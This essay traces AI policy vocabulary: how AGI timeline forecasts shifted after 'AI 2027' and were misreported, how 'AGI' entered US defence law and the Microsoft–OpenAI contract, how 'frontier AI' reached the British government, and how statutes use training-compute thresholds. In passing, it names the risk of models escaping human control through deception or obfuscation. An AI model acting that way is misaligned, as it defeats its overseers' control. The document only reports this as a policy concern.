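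The date in *AI 2027* was less firm than the title suggested. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The year 2027 was only their mode, or single most likely year, as a note added to the scenario that November makes clear. Lifland also says that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any one of them is improbable.

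AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the group that produced the scenario, sets out both forecasters' medians as far back as records allow:

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
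| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between the scenario's publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by two to three years. *The Guardian* reported this more dramatically, writing that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the *Irish Examiner* reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The revised forecast was about when AI would be able to write software by itself and then improve itself. "Timeline for AI doom" presents it as a forecast of extinction, but a forecaster can expect AGI in 2030 without expecting everyone to die shortly afterwards.

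The AI Futures Project found three mistakes in the coverage by *The Guardian* and others. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several compared the group's old most likely year (the mode) with a new median or with a different output of its model. Several attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings, the default on the project's website. The project included *The Independent* among the outlets it corrected, though that article quoted Kokotajlo's correct summary. He said that the group already expected a date later than 2027 when it published its forecast, and that it now expected a slightly later one.

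The forecasters were partly to blame. They had put the mode in the title, and they admit they did not report their old medians or new mode very prominently. After the articles appeared, they changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings.

The error continued after the correction. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in Auton AI News that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. His actual figure was December 2030, and 2034 probably came from the website's old default. The article was also out of date, because by October the forecasters had been moving their estimates earlier for half a year.

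*The Guardian*'s story explained the jargon. Briefly's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* calls timelines "a fixture in communities devoted to AI safety" and adds that ChatGPT "vastly accelerated" them. A general reader could follow this but might easily take "accelerated" to mean that AGI itself had come closer, rather than that people's forecasts had changed.

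### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The group revised its forecasts three more times in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

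The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

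Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Their own model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The revision depends a good deal on METR's estimate, which was rough. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the old pace. But several simpler calculations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group published quickly, warned of possible errors, and used the forecast to argue for a pause in frontier development.

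Others expect a longer wait. On 27 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. In Patel's summary, Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both think the nearer possibility is likely enough that governments need a plan for it, although a headline comparing Kokotajlo's 2027 with Erdil's 2040 would make them look like opponents.

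The recent record favours forecasters who expected fast progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that the public, AI experts and professional-grade "superforecasters" had all underestimated progress. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he found that his own numbers were also too low. Eighteen months of good predictions about benchmarks and products is limited evidence about when AI will replace every researcher.

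### How Washington took up the words

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put an AGI program first among its 32 recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. According to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems as good as or better than people "across all cognitive domains" that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The two parts of this definition set different standards, since an AI as capable as an ordinary person in every domain might meet the first, while one that beats the best human at everything is closer to what Bostrom called superintelligence. The commission gave no detailed investment plan for reaching either standard.

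In March 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein said that people in government and the laboratories used to expect AGI in five to 15 years and now spoke of two or three. By AGI they meant AI that can do basically anything a person can do at a computer, and do it better. Buchanan said the standard definition was a system capable of almost any cognitive task a human can do. Despite the headline, he was not sure that such a system would exist within about four years, though he expected something like it.

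Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. This does not show that Vance believed its dates or changed any policy because of it.

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced a defence bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), that would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior Pentagon officials. The bill defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and distinguished them from narrow systems built for specific tasks. Because the definition requires only potential, a system might qualify before it had matched human intelligence.

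A revised version became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) uses "artificial general intelligence" four times. But as Kraus (2026) pointed out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, it removes the term from the committee's name and leaves out the definition, although Congress did define "innovation ecosystem". When negotiators released the compromise text, DefenseScoop still used the term in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

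The law calls for AGI timelines without using the word. Rounds's bill would have had the committee study the "current trajectory" of AI, but the final text calls for the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could enable AGI, "across multiple time horizons". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes this duty as analysing AGI "trajectories and timelines", and takes some credit for the provision's survival in the final negotiations. The wording doesn't prove that forum forecasts inspired the provision, because military planners have long made their own forecasts. But the law calls for a range of possible futures, so a single date would not satisfy it.

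The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any existing system, assess what adversaries might do with AGI, and plan ways for people to override AI in military use. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it had done so by 30 June. The committee expires at the end of 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher.

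Proposals for the next defence bill also used the term "AGI". With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists one proposal to add China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, and another to make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for threats from AGI. By September 2026 the White House preferred the term "super intelligence" and issued an executive order on it, which Robles (2026) covered in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

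### The contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a more exact definition of AGI because money depended on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to what came next. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague to settle such a dispute.

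*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the two companies' attempts to define AGI. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than "human-level" ability, but it isn't a measure of ability. A very popular chatbot might earn $100 billion without matching people at most tasks, while competition might keep profits far below that even for a machine that could do everything.

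In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. The panel reduced the problem of OpenAI judging its own claim. The new terms also made AGI matter less, since several important rights no longer depended on it.

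In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. Willison and The Verge both read this as the end of the AGI clause, which had tied the terms to an event that nobody could identify.

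### Is AGI too vague to plan by?

Officials and companies have used the same three letters for quite different thresholds:

| Text | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|
| Gubrud's paper, 1997 | Rivals the brain and is usable wherever industry or the military needs human intelligence |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work |
| Microsoft–OpenAI agreement, 2023 | Able to generate about $100 billion in profits |
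| US-China commission, 2024 | Equals or beats people in all cognitive domains |
| Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Has the potential to match people across most cognitive tasks |
| Defence act, December 2025 | No definition |

An AI that did most office work well but could not repair a pipe or run a laboratory might meet the bill's definition but not Gubrud's. A planner who read that AGI was five years away would need to know which definition the forecaster was using.

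*Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and that researchers should name specific goals and say whom these would benefit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that the term had caught on mainly as a reaction to "narrow AI". He also said that a human being would not be an AGI by the standard people now attach to the term, because people know little at first and learn on the job.

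In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues reject the forecasts themselves. They call claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious and consider the reckless construction of data centres in the race for AGI a bigger threat. If they are right, a better definition would only help officials prepare for the wrong threat. But Erdil, who is much more cautious than Kokotajlo, still gives a 20% chance of AI that surpasses human experts before 2029, and defence ministries routinely prepare for less likely events.

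Defenders of the term "AGI" usually answer the complaint about vagueness by saying that officials need a word for a threshold they must prepare for before anyone can describe it exactly. Basumallik and colleagues think the steering committee could make the Pentagon plan for threats and opportunities it might otherwise neglect, though they warn that it could also become a box-ticking exercise. The committee can begin work without deciding exactly where AGI starts, because the law covers systems more advanced than today's, "including" those that approach or achieve AGI.

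This reply is convincing for a committee's agenda but not for a rule that takes effect on the day AGI arrives. The Microsoft contract shows that under such a rule each side has an interest in its own definition, and that the definition has to be one an outsider can check. Forecasters have dealt with the same difficulty by using narrower milestones, such as the automated coder, which depend on what a company would be willing to give up. Pentagon officials could do something similar in the report they owe Congress by 31 January 2027 by stating which abilities they are preparing for, with a probability for each date.

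## How "frontier AI" reached the British government

On 7 September 2023 the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It defined "frontier AI" in words that a British think tank had published two months earlier, and in November it held an international summit on the subject.

### Who coined the term?

In October 2023, while the government was publicising the summit, Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, complained online that ministers had let the AI industry set the agenda. He also said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI-risk researcher, asked for a source. He said the first proper definition he could find was in a 2023 paper with a few OpenAI co-authors, but he understood that people had used the term earlier.

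The exchange prompted Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, to look for earlier uses. Her blog post *Frontier AI* (Making Science Public, 2023) starts with the Oxford English Dictionary, which had no entry for "frontier AI" but gave a 1955 example of "frontier technology" that referred to guided missiles. In the news database Nexis, "frontier AI" first appeared around 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that China would train scientists to work on "frontier AI-related science issues", and in April *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Scopus, a database of academic articles, had only nine that used the phrase. The earliest was a 2019 article on medicine by Chinese researchers.

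OpenAI therefore did not coin the phrase. In these early examples, "frontier" meant "leading-edge" and mostly described research. The use of "frontier AI" for a defined class of models seems to date from 2023. In May of that year, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues applied the word to models whose ability was close to or above the average of the most capable existing models, and which differed from other models in scale, design or behaviour. No laboratory use from before 2023 has been found, but one may exist, because news and journal databases omit internal documents and most company blogs.

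The paper Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind, *Frontier AI Regulation*, came out that July. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) quote Shevlane's definition in a footnote but give a different one themselves. The lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank that began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Of the 24 authors, four gave OpenAI as an affiliation, two gave Google DeepMind and one gave Microsoft. OpenAI posted the paper on its website, as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), with an abstract that refers to "what we term 'frontier AI' models". Readers who found it there could easily have credited the company with the term.

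Anderljung and Korinek (2024), who co-wrote the July paper, said in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that "we introduced the term" in that paper. The phrase was at least five years older than the paper, but the paper's definition was new, and it was the one that reached the British government.

### From April to November 2023

At the start of 2023, British policy was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A white paper that March called rules for foundation models premature, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of this policy. In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose name did not refer to danger and whose main purpose was to help Britain develop and adopt such models.

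In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. They discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Sunak announced the summit in June and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, to lead the taskforce. The taskforce now turned towards safety. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

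In their paper, published on 6 July, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Such a model might escape human control through deception, enable catastrophic cyberattacks, produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They argued that these models needed their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and the models can spread quickly through theft or open publication. They proposed safety standards, compulsory reporting and possibly licences for developers.

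Four days later, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager summarized the paper in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published on GovAI's website. They reworded the definition slightly and asked how their scheme would fit with Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce.

The term was spreading in Washington too. On 20 July the Center for a New American Security, a think tank where Anderljung also held a post, published its advice to the White House, *Response to OSTP* (2023). It concentrated on "frontier" systems, which it placed at the frontier of both "capabilities and risks". The same month, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would follow certain safety practices, and the White House document on these promises also used "frontier".

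On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, described frontier models as large models that can perform many tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", leaving danger out of the definition. Taken literally, this excluded every model on the market, since none could exceed the most advanced of them. Yet only companies that had deployed frontier models could join. The Forum now defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. It chose this looser test so that more organizations could take part.

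The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name in its first progress report, where it explained that more capable AI could increase threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) quotes the definition the government gave with the new name. The table shows this definition beside the two earlier versions.

| Part of the definition | Abstract of the paper, 6 July | GovAI's summary, 10 July | British government, September |
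|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | "highly capable foundation models" | "highly capable foundation models" | "highly capable foundation models" |
| Possible danger | "could possess dangerous capabilities" | "could have dangerous capabilities" | "could have dangerous capabilities" |
| Degree of danger | "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" | "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" | "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |

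The government's full 20-word definition matches the one in GovAI's summary word for word. Both differ from the paper's abstract, so whoever wrote the government's version almost certainly copied it from the summary.

Several people could have brought the term into government. Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board, David Krueger helped plan its research, and its staff included people from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Divya Siddarth, a co-author of the July paper, was about to join on secondment. But the AI-risk community was not the taskforce's only source of advice, as the board also included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and a family doctor.

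On 19 September, the ministerial statement *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023) said that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security". The government had therefore adopted the term and the claim that these models might be very dangerous, but not the policy of compulsory standards and licences. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". On 2 November, eight weeks after the renaming, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

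### Two meanings of "frontier"

By the end of October the government was using a different definition. The UK government's introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is very close to the Frontier Model Forum's first definition, with "match or" added so that existing models count. The introduction says its definition builds on those from civil society and companies, and the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) calls it the government's "chosen definition".

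The September definition depends on how dangerous a model could be, while the October one depends on how it compares with other models. GPT-4 met only the October definition. It was one of the most advanced models available in 2023, but Anderljung and colleagues judged that no model then in use appeared to have the dangerous abilities they described.

Suppose a company releases a model that can design a new virus capable of causing a pandemic. If the model is also the best of its day, it is frontier AI in both senses. Five years later, it will probably no longer be frontier AI in the relative sense, because better models will exist. But it will still be able to design the virus, so it will remain frontier AI in the danger-based sense unless society has found a good defence, such as a very fast way to make vaccines.

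The two senses were easy to confuse in 2023 because they applied to nearly the same models. Nobody could reliably predict which models would turn out to be dangerous, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with those that advanced the state of the art. They thought regulators should assume that the next generation "could" be dangerous enough to qualify. In 2024 Anderljung and Korinek combined the two senses, defining frontier models as those at the frontier of capabilities that could also threaten public safety.

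The taskforce also mixed the senses. It wrote in its progress report that in June the technology department had employed only one frontier AI researcher, who had "3 years of experience in frontier AI". This makes sense only if "frontier" means "leading-edge", because under the government's September definition, frontier AI might not have existed yet.

Under the relative definition, the summit could discuss existing models. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the event, names the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. But the agenda concentrated on misuse, such as help with biological attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. A newspaper reader could easily have concluded that ChatGPT already posed these dangers, a claim that does not appear in the July paper.

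Specialists disagreed about which sense regulators should use. Toner and Fist, in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, preferred the relative one, although Fist had co-written the July paper. They pointed out that a danger-based category would eventually include models far behind the state of the art, which is not what people normally mean by a frontier. Some of Fist's co-authors on the July paper also preferred the relative sense, because a regulator could apply it without first establishing whether a model was dangerous.

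The relative sense has a serious gap, since a model can be dangerous without being among the best. The British annex predicted that open-source models, which anyone can download, would keep improving behind the frontier. Neither the paper nor the Forum counts specialized systems, however dangerous they are. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery program that researchers had set to look for poisons. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, but did not count as frontier AI because it was not a foundation model. The summit's organizers added a few such systems to the agenda separately.

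Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI gives an earlier example of how hard it is to define a moving frontier. In the 1990s, US export rules defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, and computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the figure six times within a decade. Maas collected 101 definitions and observed that people often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. A law written for one of these categories can easily fail to cover the intended systems if its drafters had another category in mind.

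### Advice on choosing words

Some members of the AI-risk community thought carefully about how their terms would sound to officials. The 2023 Effective Altruism Forum guide *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* was written partly for people trying to improve government policy on AI risk. It mentions the Frontier Model Forum but still calls the British taskforce by its old name, so it probably dates from between late July and early September. It advises readers to choose terms that fit the systems they have in mind and don't have "unnecessarily negative connotations" for their audience.

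| Term | Points in its favour | Points against it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Exact when the subject is the most advanced models; suggests discovery and innovation | Leaves out dangerous models behind the frontier; may make the speaker seem sympathetic to industry |
| Advanced AI | Neutral and free of jargon | Needs a definition of "advanced" |
| General-purpose AI | Sounds less like science fiction than "AGI"; people associate it less with Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Covers systems of very different ability |
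| AGI | Conveys a wide range of abilities | Sounds like science fiction or marketing; may encourage a race |
| Transformative AI | Avoids creating hype | Jargon that experts interpret differently |
| Superintelligence | Makes clear that the system is much smarter than people | Sounds like science fiction; likely to put off people in AI ethics |

According to the guide, "frontier" was likely to be well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. It cited President Kennedy's "New Frontier" programme and a proposed science law, the Endless Frontier Act. These two names are weak evidence, and one person consulted for the guide associated the word with American expansion and colonialism. In the guide, "superintelligence" and "transformative AI" were typically the worst choices for audiences without technical knowledge.

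Hogarth's vocabulary changed as the guide would have recommended. Before taking charge of the taskforce, he wrote a newspaper article about "God-like AI". The guide called that phrase intuitive and powerful but warned that it might make some people keener to build such a system. Hogarth's official report a few months later was about "frontier AI".

The guide is direct evidence that people in the community weighed the political associations of words as well as their accuracy. It did not create the term, and there is no evidence that British officials read it. One commenter pointed out that the British government was already using "frontier AI" in its goals for the summit. Campaigners on most subjects give each other similar advice, and this author published it openly. But a policy paper about "frontier AI" may come from someone who is mainly worried about superintelligence, so the use of the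 milder term is poor evidence that the writer holds milder views.

Nerlich noticed that the definitions published in 2023 linked "frontier" to danger, whereas the word had traditionally suggested innovation. She compared the word to the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit, because "frontier" can suggest pioneering technology or a threat to human existence. This ambiguity suited a government that wanted both to attract AI companies and to test their products for danger.

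### Who sets the agenda?

Stilgoe thought the risks on the summit's agenda were mostly imaginary and that the government should have discussed people's "actual hopes and fears for AI". At a fringe event the day before the summit opened, he and others planned to talk about subjects like policing, workers' rights, privacy and AI's effect on the climate. The government replied that other national and international processes were already dealing with bias, misinformation and automation.

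Stilgoe was wrong about who coined the term, but his complaint about industry influence has better support. Employees of three AI companies helped write the July paper, and the government's October definition closely followed one from a body that four companies had founded. However, the government had told the taskforce to test models so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", though the taskforce could do this only because the companies had agreed to give it access.

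Other critics objected to what the term encouraged governments to do. Ritchie and colleagues report that Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, feared in 2023 that frontier regulation would centralize power. Gina Helfrich rejected the term in a 2024 paper and objected to the focus on speculative risks to national security.

In an article listed by the European University Institute, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues ask who defines the agenda for "frontier AI", who controls the means of producing it and who benefits. They contrast the talk of a historic turning point in 2023 with the modest results, which were mainly voluntary promises, non-binding codes and safety institutes with few powers. They want to treat AI as a global public utility under democratic control. They object to private companies deciding what to build, so changing the definition of "frontier AI" would not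 satisfy them.

The complaint was still current three years later, in September 2026, when Scott (2026) discussed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on the news site ScheerPost. The letter proposed government-backed management of frontier models, and Scott warned that the plan could make a few companies indispensable both for defining the dangers and for writing the rules. He used "frontier AI" in the relative sense, as the industry's term for its most advanced models.

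Defenders of the term answer that it keeps regulation narrow. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected a frontier model to cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power. Rules for such models would apply to a "handful" of rich companies and place few or no burdens on anyone else. Rules for all foundation models could also affect universities and small firms. Anderljung and Korinek conceded that the extra costs might leave even fewer companies able to compete at the frontier. They proposed subsidies for smaller developers and stronger use of antitrust law.

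This answers the worry about small firms well, but it does not settle who decides what counts as dangerous. Rules that cover only a few companies may make regulators more dependent on those companies for technical knowledge. The July paper acknowledged this risk and recommended consulting academics and civil society before implementing any of its proposals. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called suspicion of their industry co-authors "healthy". That summer, two of the paper's lead authors discussed it with Howard in GovAI's webinar *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* (2023).

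Britain's Labour Party adopted the narrow approach without using the word "frontier". Its 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election, but Ritchie and colleagues noted a year later that it had not yet passed such a law.

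## "Frontier model" as a legal category

Labour's manifesto could promise rules for "the most powerful AI models" without saying which models it meant. A statute has to be more exact, because companies need to know whether it applies to them and courts need to know whether a company has broken it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, if the term were left undefined, some companies would spend money obeying rules that did not apply to them, others would break the rules by accident, and the public would get more lawsuits and less protection.

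The phrase "the most advanced models" is also relative, so a company may not know in advance which rules to follow. It might start training what looks like the world's most capable model in January, then find in June that three competitors have released better ones.

### From a phrase to a number

Drafters replaced the phrase with a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and training adjusts them through vast numbers of additions and multiplications. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares tallying these operations to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and models that take more operations to train tend to be more capable. But the count is only a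 proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a definition with several layers of proxies can easily stop serving its purpose.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had given very similar examples of what a frontier model might do in their paper that July.

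A company could not be sure whether its model met this description without testing it, so the order added a temporary rule until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. Under this rule, the reporting duties would apply to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (1 followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. According to Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed the higher threshold at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

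### The definitions side by side

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went through two very different definitions. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, *or* any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The second test would have caught powerful models that better methods had made possible with less computing. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million. If computing prices fell so far that a company could train such a model for $20 million, only the May version would cover it.

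Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the country. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law defines a frontier model only by the number of computing operations used to train it, with no cost test, and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

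New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which used a different definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is practically identical to California's, and so is the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

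In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much wider bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. They introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Both bills use the same threshold.

| Text | Legal term | Training operations | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Over 10²⁶, or over 10²³ for mainly biological data, as a temporary rule | None | Revoked January 2025 |
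| California SB 1047, final version | Covered model | Over 10²⁶, or at least 3 × 10²⁵ spent on fine-tuning a covered model | Cost over $100 million, or over $10 million for fine-tuning | Vetoed 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Over 10²⁶, including later training | Strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Frontier model | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
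| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model | Same as California | Same as California | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ | Developers need over $50 million in revenue to be covered at all | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier model | Over 10²⁶, including later training | Duties increase with the developer's size | Introduced 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees |
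| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |

Either federal text would matter more than the state laws if it passed. The June draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois most. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

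Unlike the American categories, the EU's is based on "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption that it has these capabilities, and the developer can rebut it by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also add a model trained with fewer operations, after considering factors such as its test results and number of users.

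The American threshold does not depend on how a model compares with others or on how dangerous it is, the two senses of "frontier" that the British government used in 2023. In February 2025, by Maldonado's account, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations. It will remain a frontier model in California however outdated it becomes, unless the legislature changes the definition.

### Working out whether a model counts

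A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times its number of parameters, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 34 trillion tokens therefore needs about

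6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is 2% above California's threshold. A model with half as many parameters and the same training data needs half as many operations, which puts it outside California's definition but still at about five times the EU's threshold. If the developer trained this smaller model on twice as much text, California's law would apply to it too.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Frontier model in California? | Presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU? |
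|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 34 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
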